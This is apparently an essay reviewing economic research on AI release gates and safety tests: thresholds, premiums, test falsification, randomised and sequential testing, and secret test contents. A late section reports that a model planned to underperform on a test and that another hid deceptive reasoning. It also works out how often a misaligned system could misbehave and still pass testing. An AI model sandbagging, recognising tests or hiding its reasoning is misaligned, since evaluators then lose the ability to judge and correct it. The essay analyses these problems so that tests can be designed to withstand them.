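They also allow for "window dressing", which is effort that raises the result but not the product's value. If both kinds of effort affect results in the same way, no publication rule can favour one over the other, and the developer picks the cheapest mix. If the two kinds affect different parts of the range, the designer can pool results where window dressing has the most influence. When window dressing is the cheaper way to raise the average result, the best rule in the family of distributions they analyse depends on what else it does. Upper censorship is best if window dressing adds relatively more to the spread of results than real effort does, and lower censorship is best if it adds relatively more to the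 average.

### Paying the safer of two

A designer that doubts whether buyers will reward safety could offer its own reward. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers bid by spending money on safety. The regulator rejects any model below a threshold and pairs the others at random. Both models in a pair may be released, but the developer of the safer one also receives a premium. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that the premium could resemble the tax credits given to makers of electric vehicles, or the faster review that the FDA grants to important drugs.

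With a threshold alone, every developer in the model spends just enough to reach it, because all start from nothing. The premium makes each developer spend more. The extra spending equals the chance of meeting a rival that values the premium less, multiplied by the average value such rivals place on it. Suppose reaching the threshold costs 0.5, and developers' combined values for release and the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer that values the premium at 0.2 then spends about 0.555, and one that values it at 0.5, the most the model allows, spends about 0.69.

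The premium also attracts developers that would not have recovered the cost of passing from release alone. In simulations with 100,000 developers, Bornstein and colleagues found that participation was about 15 per cent higher and safety spending about 20 per cent higher than with a threshold alone. The improvement disappeared when the threshold was very cheap or very expensive to reach.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

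- Every developer gets the same safety for the same money.
- Developers know how their rivals' valuations are distributed, but not what any particular rival's valuation is.
- The developer and the regulator test on data drawn from the same source, so the developer knows what score to expect.
- The premium is worth no more to a developer than release.

Frontier AI violates at least the first two of these assumptions. There are only a handful of developers and the leader is well known, so the leader could expect to win with little extra effort, and the others would have little reason to go beyond the threshold. Developers also release models at different times, so a regulator might have to delay the premium until a suitable rival appeared. A larger prize for a high score also makes it more profitable to prepare for the test, and Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the safety evaluation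 to future work.

### When a minimum lowers safety

A minimum can also weaken existing incentives. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the maker of a general-purpose model invests in safety first, and then a specialist firm adapts the model and may improve its safety further. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each firm's cost grows with the square of its own contribution.

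With costs and revenue set to 1 and an even split, the maker brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.4, the maker can stop investing, because the specialist will still find it worthwhile to raise safety from 0 to 0.4 alone. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The maker's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a lower one changes nothing. In the paper's own example, the firms negotiate the split after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49, and safety falls to that level.

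The paper proves that some minimum below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue and only the specialist is regulated. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the maker has the larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because the final product must meet it.

Setting minimums for both firms can do much better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the maker and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would prefer this outcome to no regulation, but they cannot reach it by promises, because once the maker had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised.

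A release gate is most dangerous when it tests only the finished product and sets the threshold slightly below the level of safety the market already provides. Testing the underlying model as well would stop its developer from leaving all the safety work to the customers who build on it.

### Whether buyers would pay for higher scores

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a similar supply chain, but finds that a safety minimum for the final product never reduces investment. The paper attributes the difference to its treatment of competition and bargaining and to its more detailed account of safety costs. Timing probably matters too. In the backfiring model, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests. In this one, the AI model's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so cutting back on safety raises its customers' costs and lowers what they will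 pay.

Buyers would also reward a higher score through that negotiation. These buyers are firms that build products on the provider's model. They lose reputation or face penalties when the model makes errors, so they pay more for one that makes fewer. The paper's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such an agency would pay the provider for further safety training, or do the training itself on its own data.

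The provider still tends to invest too little, because it pays the full cost of the training but receives only part of the benefit. If it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it keeps half of what its investment saves them. It keeps less if it charges by the amount of text processed, because such fees also discourage use of the model. Customers would be better off as a group if they paid the provider to do more, but they don't agree to do so when each negotiates separately.

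The customers often invest more in safety than is best for the industry as a whole, because each tries to gain an advantage over its competitors. They invest less when the provider invests more, but never so much less that total safety falls.

The model's main limitation for a release gate is that it covers frequent, minor errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has a reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but little reason to pay for one that is better at refusing to help with a biological weapon, because the victims would be other people. The agency might even pay less if the stricter safeguards also blocked some legitimate requests. The model is also purely theoretical. It includes no data on what buyers pay, and it assumes that they already know how safe each AI system is.

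Published scores would thus probably encourage investment in reliability more than in preventing catastrophe, where the designer needs it most. Larger fines for accidents would make customers willing to pay more for safety. The paper finds that these fines increase total investment but lower profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. A premium paid by the regulator has an advantage for risks that fall mainly on outsiders, because it can depend on the scores that matter to the public, whether or not customers value them.

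## Separating real improvement from preparation for the test

Thresholds, published scores and premiums all reward developers for raising the score, however they do it. The earlier comparison favoured a pass-fail rule on the assumption that each point gained on the test reflected an equal gain in real safety. If preparing for the specific test raises the score with less investment than improving safety does, developers will prepare for the test, and the designer will have to reconsider where to put the threshold, how to combine tests and what to do with models that fall short.

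### A standard above the true requirement

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies the extreme case in which no improvement is real. The developer knows how the test works and can secretly make a model look safer than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. This cost can include engineering, expected fines and loss of reputation. The designer wants to approve every model above the break-even level of safety and refuse every model below it.

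In one of the paper's graphs, safety is spread evenly between −3 and 2, where 0 is the designer's break-even point. The designer's payoff from releasing a model equals the model's safety level, and the developer's payoff from release is 1. Exaggerating a model's safety by *d* reduces the developer's payoff by γ*d*/(1 + *d*), so a higher γ makes faking less worthwhile. A designer that could see true safety would gain 0.4 on average across all models.

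When γ is 2, a developer will pay to exaggerate by up to 1. The designer has to raise the threshold by that amount to keep out every unsafe model, as in the earlier example where preparation raised only the score. A threshold of 1 gives the designer the full 0.4, compared with 0.3 for a threshold at break-even. Developers of safe models between 0 and 1 have to fake the difference, spending on average 61 per cent of what release is worth to them. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because it gets safe models approved, and they prove that the best test must induce it.

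This is awkward in a safety rule, because a developer that refuses on principle to fake anything can be denied release even though its model is safe. The designer also needs to know how much faking costs. If γ is really 1.3, a threshold of 1 passes every model above −2.33, and the designer's average gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.14.

With γ at 1.3, developers will exaggerate by up to 3.33, so even a threshold at 2, the top of the scale, admits models from −1.33 upwards. The designer does better by always approving a score of 2 and giving lower scores a chance of approval just large enough that a 2 is not worth faking. A score just below break-even then has a 13 per cent chance of approval, which falls to zero at −1.33. Developers of unsafe models gain nothing by faking, and the paper assumes that indifferent developers do what suits the designer. Developers of safe models fake a 2 and are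 certain to be approved.

When γ is 1, exaggerating by any amount costs less than release is worth, so every developer can reach every threshold. The best rule then also cuts the chance of approval for the top scores to 80 per cent, because a higher chance would tempt the developers of very unsafe models to exaggerate.

| Cost of faking (γ) | Threshold at break-even | Best single threshold | Best rule of any kind |
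|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1.3 | −0.500 | 0.222 | 0.393 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0 (refuse all) | 0.306 |

Augias and Perez-Richet found that randomised approval did not help when all improvement was real. Here it helps a great deal once faking improvement takes little investment, but it also gives a chance of approval to some models that the designer knows it would rather refuse. A regulator would struggle to defend approving about one in eight of the models just short of the standard, especially if the hazard were a biological weapon.

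The designer can build the randomness into a test that recommends approval or refusal, so it would not have to hold a visible lottery. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a designer able to commit to such a test gains nothing from also committing to an approval rule. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise finds that, in several leading settings where evidence can be manipulated, a rule based on scores achieves the best outcome and a third party can make the decision without any commitment.

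### When the designer can see the faking

If faking is free and hidden, the designer can't learn anything from a test. If the designer can see how much a developer has faked, and can commit to refusing any developer that fakes at all, it can sort models perfectly. Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a designer that sees the faking but cannot commit to that threat. For this designer, adding an extra grade can partly replace the threat.

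Suppose that 30 per cent of models are safe and worth 2 each to the designer, while 70 per cent are unsafe and worth −2 each. Faking is free, and the developer decides how often to fake before it knows whether its model is safe. Under a simple pass-or-fail test, the developer fakes a pass for an unsafe model three times in seven. If it faked more often, the average passing model would have negative value to the designer. At this rate the average value is zero, so the designer gains nothing.

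Now suppose the evaluator adds a borderline grade and gives it at random to a third of safe models and a seventh of unsafe ones. It passes the remaining safe models and fails the remaining unsafe ones. Half of the borderline models are safe, so the designer is barely willing to release them. Any faking would put more unsafe models in this group, and the designer would then refuse to release any of them. The developer would lose at least as many approvals this way as it could gain by faking passes, so it has no reason to fake. The designer's average gain is 0.4, two thirds of what it would get with perfect information.

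In practice, an evaluator might be able to detect test-specific preparation by inspecting training data for material that resembles the test. If it can, a credible threat to reject any model prepared this way is simpler than the extra grade and works better.

### Two requirements that pull apart

A single score hides how hard it is for a model to meet several requirements at once. A medical assistant should refuse to help someone poison a relative but should answer a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. A developer can meet either requirement alone by making the assistant stricter or more lenient, but can meet both only if the assistant can tell the two kinds of request apart. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) study which tests to set in such cases and whether to give them together or one after another.

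Let *x* be the assistant's strictness and *y* its discernment, both measured from the point where it just meets both requirements. It passes the misuse test if 2*x* + *y* is at least 0, and the emergency test if *y* − 2*x* is at least 0. Release is worth $100 million to the developer, and moving the assistant one unit of distance in the plane of *x* and *y* costs $10 million, so no developer will move it more than 10 units.

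An assistant at *x* = 4 and *y* = −8, for example, is strict but undiscerning. It barely passes the misuse test and badly fails the emergency test. If any change the developer makes is real and lasting, and the evaluator runs both tests on the same version, the cheapest way to pass is to move the assistant to *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, which costs 89 million. The developer pays, and the released assistant meets both requirements.

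If the evaluator runs the misuse test first and the emergency test later, the developer can pass the first test without changing anything. The developer then makes the assistant more lenient, moving it to *x* = −2.4 and *y* = −4.8 for 72 million. The public gets this version, which passes the emergency test but would now fail the misuse test.

Qiu and Shan prove that when changes are real, simultaneous tests set exactly at the true requirements achieve the best possible outcome, whatever the developers' starting points and costs. Giving the tests in a random order works equally well if the developer does not learn which test came first and the requirements do not conflict too sharply. In the example, a random order would make the developer's shortcut succeed only half the time, so the developer would rather pay the extra 17 million to be certain of passing.

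When changes last only for the test, the best procedure is different because the designer has to make the tests stricter than the true requirements. If both tests were set at the true requirements, the developer of the first assistant would move it to *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 only for the test, and the public would get it at *x* = 4 and *y* = −8. Moving each test 10 units beyond the true requirement keeps out every unsafe assistant, because an assistant that fails a true requirement is more than 10 units from the stricter test, which is farther than any developer is willing to move it.

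Stricter tests also reject some safe assistants, but giving the tests in a fixed order can reduce this problem. An assistant at *x* = 6 and *y* = 13 meets both true requirements and already passes the stricter misuse test. To pass both stricter tests at once, its developer would have to fake a move of 11.1 units, which costs more than release is worth. If the misuse test comes first, the developer can pass it honestly and then fake extra leniency for the emergency test, at a cost of 96 million. The fixed order therefore admits this safe assistant and still admits no unsafe ones.

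Qiu and Shan prove that when changes are fake, giving tests in the best fixed order does at least as well as any random order and better than any simultaneous procedure. Their main results assume a designer whose overriding aim is to admit nobody unqualified, which suits a gate against severe harm. They also consider a case where developers can choose between fake and real changes, with faking costing 0.2 per unit and real change 0.5. Every developer fakes in this case, and the designer has to use the stricter tests in a fixed order.

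A designer who doesn't know whether developers' changes will be real or fake has some reason to start with simultaneous tests. When changes are real, the right tests depend only on the true requirements, whereas stricter tests have to allow for the developer that can fake most easily. An evaluator can also turn some fake changes into real ones by running every test on one frozen version and allowing only that version to be released. This would stop a developer from switching between a strict assistant and a lenient one, but the developer could still train the model on the test questions before freezing it.

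Bank regulation gives some evidence that the timing of tests affects behaviour. European banks report their leverage ratio at the end of each quarter and their liquidity ratio at the end of each month. Studies cited by Qiu and Shan found that these banks cut back a form of short-term borrowing just before the quarter ended and expanded it again just after. Large American banks report both ratios daily, and Qiu and Shan say these banks have not been caught doing this. The European Central Bank responded as the theory suggests, by raising the leverage requirement above the usual 3 per cent for six banks. The two banking systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that daily reporting caused the difference in behaviour.

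### Making useful work the cheaper way to pass

A designer can try to make real improvement the better way to raise the score, instead of making preparation expensive. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) identifies when real improvement cannot be made the better way. If a developer can get better results on everything the evaluator measures by moving effort from useful work to something else, no rule based on those results can make the useful work worthwhile.

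Suppose that an hour spent on broad safeguards adds 1 point on a familiar set of questions, while an hour spent rehearsing those questions adds 2. A bigger reward for the score will only produce more rehearsal. Now add a second test with unfamiliar questions, on which an hour of safeguard work adds 1 point and rehearsal adds nothing. If the familiar test has weight *w* in the combined score and the new test has weight 1 − *w*, an hour of safeguard work adds 1 point to the combined score and an hour of rehearsal adds 2*w*. Safeguard work is the better choice as long as the familiar test counts for less than half of the combined score.

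This works only if rehearsal does not carry over to the new test. If the new questions are so similar that rehearsal adds 1 point there too, an hour of rehearsal adds 1 + *w* points, which is more than an hour of real improvement adds at any weight. The designer then has to measure something else.

Developers facing a pass-fail gate only need to score high enough to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who invest only until they are reasonably likely to pass, and who may not fully understand the rule or what causes good results. A developer that knows the rule will choose the cheapest way to pass. One that misunderstands it may do useful work by accident, or spend money on preparation that doesn't help.

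Noise can also discourage preparation. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that randomness can make a classifier more accurate and more efficient when people can invest in changing the data it uses. Suppose the pass threshold is 60 and each faked point costs 10 per cent of the value of release. If the test is exact, any developer scoring between 50 and 60 can profitably fake the remaining points. If the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, each faked point raises the chance of passing by at most 8 percentage points, which is worth less than it costs, so nobody fakes. A model with a true score of 52 then passes about 5 per cent of the time, and one with a true score of 68 about 95 per cent.

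However, if real improvement cost as much per point as faking, the noise would discourage it too. Halving the error would make a faked point near the threshold add up to 16 percentage points to the chance of passing, and faking would be worth its cost again. A more precise test can therefore attract more preparation. This fits the finding in *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) that the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively a tester can test.

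### Tests that can be recognised

Diesel cars are the best-known case of preparation that works by recognising a test. Perez-Richet and Skreta quote the US Department of Justice on "defeat devices" in cars' emissions software, which made the cars meet the limits during tests but let their emissions controls work less well the rest of the time. The cars in the Volkswagen scandal detected the test and switched temporarily to a low-emission mode. In the United States, manufacturers do most emissions testing at their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and tests some vehicles itself.

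Such software undermines the case for a higher standard, which depends on large exaggerations costing more than small ones. Recognising a test probably costs about the same whether a car is slightly or far over the limit. If faking costs a flat 20 per cent of the value of approval, the best rule in the example with safety levels from −3 to 2 approves high scores 20 per cent of the time and never approves lower ones. The designer then gains 0.08 instead of 0.4, wherever it sets the standard. It would do better to raise the penalty for cheating or to make the test harder to tell from ordinary use.

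A system can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked copying rates at particular times. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during the checks and quickly at all other times. Developers who optimise a model for its safety scores similarly risk producing one that behaves safely only during tests.

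Evaluation awareness had appeared in commercial models by 2025. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces part of the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology test. The documentation said a high score would prevent deployment, and the model planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided the exercise looked like a test of ethics and submitted the correct answers. Because this choice depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose, the correct answers are weak evidence of what it would do if it guessed differently.

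Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and correct the score. Suppose a model mentions a test in 20 per cent of runs, and behaves well in all of those and in 85 per cent of the others. Its overall score is 88 per cent, and leaving out the runs that mention a test lowers it to 85. The true figure could be lower still if the model recognised the test in other runs without mentioning it.

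Training a model not to show such reasoning could make the correction useless. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, after OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually hid the signs but kept the behaviour. Evaluators would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model not to show the signs they were looking for.

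Comparing a model's results on familiar and new prompts can help reveal preparation, whatever the model writes about the test. Suppose a model refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests in a published set and 88 per cent in a new set. Some of the nine-point drop may occur because the new requests are harder to recognise as harmful. To estimate how much, evaluators can run both sets on a model finished before the published set was released. If that model refuses 90 per cent of the published set and 87 per cent of the new one, difficulty explains about three points of the drop, and the remaining six or so may be due to preparation.

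Even this comparison can mislead if the new set measures a slightly different mix of abilities. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 consumer groups and 13 benchmarks. Language models made the strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues compared published scores with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matched most closely.

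When the evaluator made every benchmark private, the gap between scores and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three. It widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models. One of these was a clinical reasoning benchmark that mainly measured knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where developers had invested most, so scores rose even though consumers were no better served.

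In the runs with fixed rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the change came from weighting the same abilities differently. Making the tests private had little effect on what developers built. These results depend on how the simulation represents a private test, and the simulated developers had no instructions to target the private tests. The results are therefore a reason to check new test sets, but they don't measure any real market.

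### The model as a strategic party

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI systems that may respond strategically to an evaluation. A system can hide a capability but cannot fake one, so passing a hard task proves that it can do the task, while failing proves much less. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit, without knowing how capable it is or how far its aims differ from the designer's. If more capable systems have aims closer to the designer's, they have a reason to reveal what they can do, and the designer can do as well as if it knew both facts. Testing cannot help if more capable systems have aims further from the designer's, and the designer's best option is then to give every system the same permissions. Both results assume a simplified setting in which capability and aims vary together in a known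 way. Whoever runs a release gate would rarely know that relationship, so they should not treat a low capability score as proof of low capability.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* considers a system that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and faces 1,000 tests, followed by 10,000 real uses if it passes them all. If a misaligned system misbehaved in a fixed 1 per cent of cases, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can always recognise a test, a clean record provides no evidence of alignment. If it can never tell a test from real use and gains only by misbehaving after release, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 cases. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a clean record reduces the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. However, a misaligned system that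 passes misbehaves only about ten times in 10,000 uses. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment*, show that with enough tests that the system cannot tell from real use, the designer can either screen out misaligned systems or restrain them as reliably as it likes. Extra tests may add nothing if real use often contains clues that no test could contain, because a misaligned system can then behave well until it sees one.

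## Which test contents to reveal and which to keep secret

Keeping test questions unfamiliar discourages rehearsal, but it also affects honest safety work. If developers know which hazards a gate covers, they can work on those and ignore the rest. Otherwise, they must work on every hazard or risk being tested on one they neglected.

### Ten hazard areas and four tests

Suppose a model could cause harm in ten areas, such as biological weapons, computer break-ins and fraud, and the evaluator has the staff to test only four. A failure costs the developer $10 million in a tested area and nothing elsewhere. If the evaluator announces the four areas, the developer fixes those four, as long as each fix costs less than $10 million, and leaves the other six alone.

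Now suppose the evaluator picks the four areas at random after the developer has finished its work. Each area has a 40 per cent chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs the developer 4 million on average. The developer therefore fixes all ten areas if each fix costs 3 million, but none if each costs 5 million. In the second case, the public would have been safer if the evaluator had published its plans.

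This logic comes from *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), which compares testing to deterring drivers from speeding. When fines are large compared with what drivers gain by speeding, a few patrols in unknown places can slow traffic everywhere. When fines are small, hidden patrols deter hardly anyone, so the police do better to announce where they will be, because drivers will at least slow down there. Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

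The evaluator can also reveal part of its plan. If it publishes a list of seven areas and tests four of them at random, each listed area has a 57 per cent chance of being tested, and leaving it unfixed gives the developer an expected loss of 5.7 million. A fix costs 5 million, so the developer fixes all seven areas, compared with four under full disclosure and none under full secrecy. The table shows how many areas the developer fixes under each plan.

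| Cost of each fix | Four areas announced | Four drawn from all ten | Four drawn from a published list of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| $5 million | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| $8 million | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $12 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer may not know what a fix costs, and the cost will vary between developers. If a fix costs some developers 3 million and others 5 million, drawing the test from all ten areas produces more fixes in total than announcing four, as long as more than 40 per cent of developers have the lower cost. But the higher-cost developers then fix nothing before release. A designer who worries most about the least safe model on the market should announce the areas, or publish a list short enough that the higher-cost developers still make fixes.

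So far, the developer has paid a separate fine for each failure. At a release gate, one failure can block the release, so fixing only some areas isn't worthwhile. Suppose release is worth $50 million and each fix costs $4.5 million. Fixing nine areas costs $40.5 million and gives a 60 per cent chance of release, for an expected value of $30 million. Fixing all ten costs $45 million and makes release certain, so the developer fixes all ten. Under a secret draw, the developer will fix every area if release is worth more than the cost of fixing them all, and none otherwise.

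Keeping the tested hazard areas secret is therefore more likely to work for frontier developers, whose releases are probably worth far more than the fixes, than for small companies. It also depends on a failed test actually blocking release, because a developer that expects to fix whatever the test finds and then pass has much less reason to fix anything in advance.

### When only the developer knows which work is cheap

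Secrecy can help even if the evaluator is able to test everything. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict which part the examiners would choose.

The model has two tasks, one of which takes more effort than the other. In a pre-release safety evaluation, these could be protecting an AI model against misuse in biology and in computer security. The designer wants work on both, but only the developer knows which is easier. If the designer publishes a fixed rate of reward for each task, the developer puts all its effort into the one that gives the most reward for its effort. To get balanced work, the designer would have to set a higher rate for the harder task, but it doesn't know which task that is.

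Letting developers choose between two reward schemes does not solve the problem, because each would choose the scheme that gives a higher reward for the task it finds easier, and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published schemes with fixed rates can get both kinds of developer to work on both tasks.

Their alternative is to toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher reward rate, and to hide the result from the developer until the work is done. A developer that dislikes risk enough will hedge by working on both tasks. Suppose the harder task takes 50% more effort than the easier one, and only the task the coin picks earns a reward, at a rate of 1. A developer with a risk aversion of 1 still puts all its effort into the easier task. In the model's units, a developer with a risk aversion of 4 puts 0.22 into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one, and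 at a risk aversion of 8 the figures are 0.19 and 0.14.

The designer has to compensate the developer for bearing this risk. Ederer and colleagues show that at least one published scheme does better than secrecy if the developer has no private knowledge of its costs, if it is not risk-averse enough to hedge, or if the designer has little need for balance between the two tasks. Secrecy does better when, for example, the two tasks have similar costs, or when the developer is very risk-averse and the evaluator can measure performance accurately.

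These results cover only rewards that rise linearly with performance. A designer free to publish any scheme, however complicated, could do better than the coin toss. A release gate can require a pass on both tasks, so working on only one is useless even if nothing is hidden. The coin toss is therefore more relevant to a combined score, in which strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

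### Hazards the evaluator has not thought of

A public list of requirements cannot include a hazard the evaluator does not know about. The developer may know about it, since large AI companies have test suites that they never publish. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask how an evaluator could get developers to act on such knowledge.

In their setup, a task is anything that measures a model's performance, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. Each task is weighted by how much it matters to society. The evaluator and the developer each know some of the tasks, and the developer may know more. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn results into a score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best, while the evaluator wants the model with the best weighted average across all tasks.

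Truong and colleagues first show that a published fixed set of tasks offers no guarantee. They take any such set and the models that do best on it, then add a task outside the set on which a different model does best, and make that task important enough to outweigh the whole set. Society would now prefer the different model, but the developer has no reason to build it. This is a worst case, and a fixed set may work well if the skills it tests carry over to everything else that matters, but the evaluator cannot confirm this for tasks it does not know.

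The alternative is the single-sample mechanism, in which the evaluator picks one task at random from those it holds, keeps the choice secret until the model is finished, and scores the model on that task alone. The developer's best response is to maximise the model's average performance over all the tasks the evaluator might hold, weighted by how likely the developer thinks each one is.

Suppose the evaluator has tests for four of ten hazard areas, and the developer knows about all ten but not which ones the evaluator can test. If the developer thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested, it will work on all ten, including the six that the evaluator cannot test. The secret works only as long as the developer overestimates how many areas the evaluator can test. A former employee or a careless technical report could reveal how few tests there are, and the developer would then work on only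 four areas.

Society's loss from the developer's choice is at most 4*B* times the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the tasks' importance and their true importance. *B* is the most that any task's score can vary from one model to another. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tasks' believed and true weights. It is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If ten areas matter equally and the developer is sure that two of them will never come up, the distance is 0.2 and the loss is at most 0.8*B*.

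If the developer rules out three areas, the distance is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2*B*. But no choice of model can lower the average score by more than *B*, so the limit is uninformative once the distance passes 0.25. The proof multiplies the distance by 4*B*, which is more than necessary. Replacing the true weights with the developer's beliefs changes any model's average score by at most *B* times the distance. This error can count twice, once for the ideal model and once for the model the developer builds, so a multiplier of 2*B* is enough. With that multiplier, the limit is useful up to a distance of 0.5.

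### How secrets wear out

A single task gives a very noisy score, so a real evaluator would use many. If it reveals them afterwards, developers gradually learn what kinds of task it prefers. Truong and colleagues study an evaluator that draws *k* tasks in each round and reveals them. If there are |*F*| tasks in all and the developer starts with correct beliefs about their importance, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

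4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|).

With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, this limit is 0.97*B* after 16 rounds and 1.01*B* after 17. From then on it is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed *B* anyway. With the tighter multiplier of 2*B*, the limit remains informative until round 50. Neither round number is a prediction of when the test will fail, since the actual loss may be far below the limit.

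The formula also assumes that developers learn slowly. It gives their initial beliefs as much weight as one observation for every existing task, or 1,000 observations in this example. If those beliefs carried the weight of only 100 observations, the original limit would be empty after two rounds.

Revealing fewer tasks per round slows down the leak but makes the score noisier. Truong and colleagues derive a compromise for an evaluator that keeps correcting its selection of tasks. If it replaces a share *ρ* of its selection in each round, and scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of *σ*, the best number is

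*k* = *σρ*|*F*| / (√(*ρ*|*F*|) − *σ*).

With 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the selection replaced each round and a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives an answer of about three tasks. The average of three such tasks has a standard error of 17 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a release decision. The answer is this low because the formula treats a unit of variance in the score as no worse than a unit of misdirected effort. To decide on releases, evaluators would have to put more weight on accuracy, accept more leakage, and replace the tests faster to compensate for the leakage.

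An evaluator can correct its test using reports of failures in use and audits that look for neglected areas. In the model, the evaluator finds large gaps more often than small ones and adds tasks around each gap it finds. Developers still learn what the evaluator prefers, but this does less harm as those preferences come to match what matters to society. Finding the tasks may be easier than adding them. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

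Individual questions also leak. In the earlier example of 200 questions drawn from a pool of 10,000, publishing the questions after each test would expose about half the pool in 35 tests. Six developers that each submit four models a year would reach 35 tests in about a year and a half. Retiring used questions keeps every test new but exhausts the pool after 50 tests. Even without publication, a developer that runs its own model during the test can record every question the evaluator sends.

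Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that relied on four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant leaving less for the others.

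With a published set, the outcome for society stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks the evaluator included. With a secret draw, the outcome came close to the best possible when the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough tasks to practise on, but not when it knew about only a few skills. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

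This experiment concerns capability coverage, meaning how many useful skills a developer trains into a model. It tested the rules only on a simulated developer, which could improve the model's skills but not fake them. Safeguards may also behave differently from academic skills. For example, one general method of refusing harmful requests might work in many hazard areas at once, and a published test of a few areas would then do more good than the simulation suggests.

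### The case for publishing: bank stress tests

Secrecy has drawbacks that none of these models include. A developer that fails a hidden test may not know what to fix, and outsiders cannot check whether the test was good. American bank regulators have argued about the same problem for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs stress tests that use its own models to estimate how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold.

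If a regulator reveals its stress-test models, banks can choose investments whose risks the models underestimate, but if it keeps them secret, banks may avoid good investments for fear of failing. Leitner and Williams (2020) analyse this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imprecise estimate from its model. A bank that buys the risky asset passes if the estimate is above a set threshold. Otherwise it fails, and has to switch to the safe asset and bear a cost.

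In a version of their example, the safe asset always pays 1. The risky asset pays 2 in normal times and somewhere between 0 and 1 in a crisis, which has a 20 per cent chance. A crisis also costs society 3.5 if the bank holds the risky asset. The risky asset is therefore good for society only if it would pay at least 0.5 in a crisis, but the bank always prefers it. Suppose the regulator's estimate can be off by up to 0.25 in either direction, with every error equally likely, and failing costs the bank 2.1.

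If the pass mark is 0.5 and the regulator reveals its estimate, a bank whose asset is worth only 0.3 will buy it whenever the estimate is above 0.5. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys the asset only if it is worth about 0.62 or more, so society loses the good investments worth between 0.5 and 0.62. Lowering the secret test's pass mark to 0.375 solves this. A bank whose asset is worth exactly 0.5 then has a 75 per cent chance of passing, which makes it indifferent between buying and not buying, and every bank with a better asset buys.

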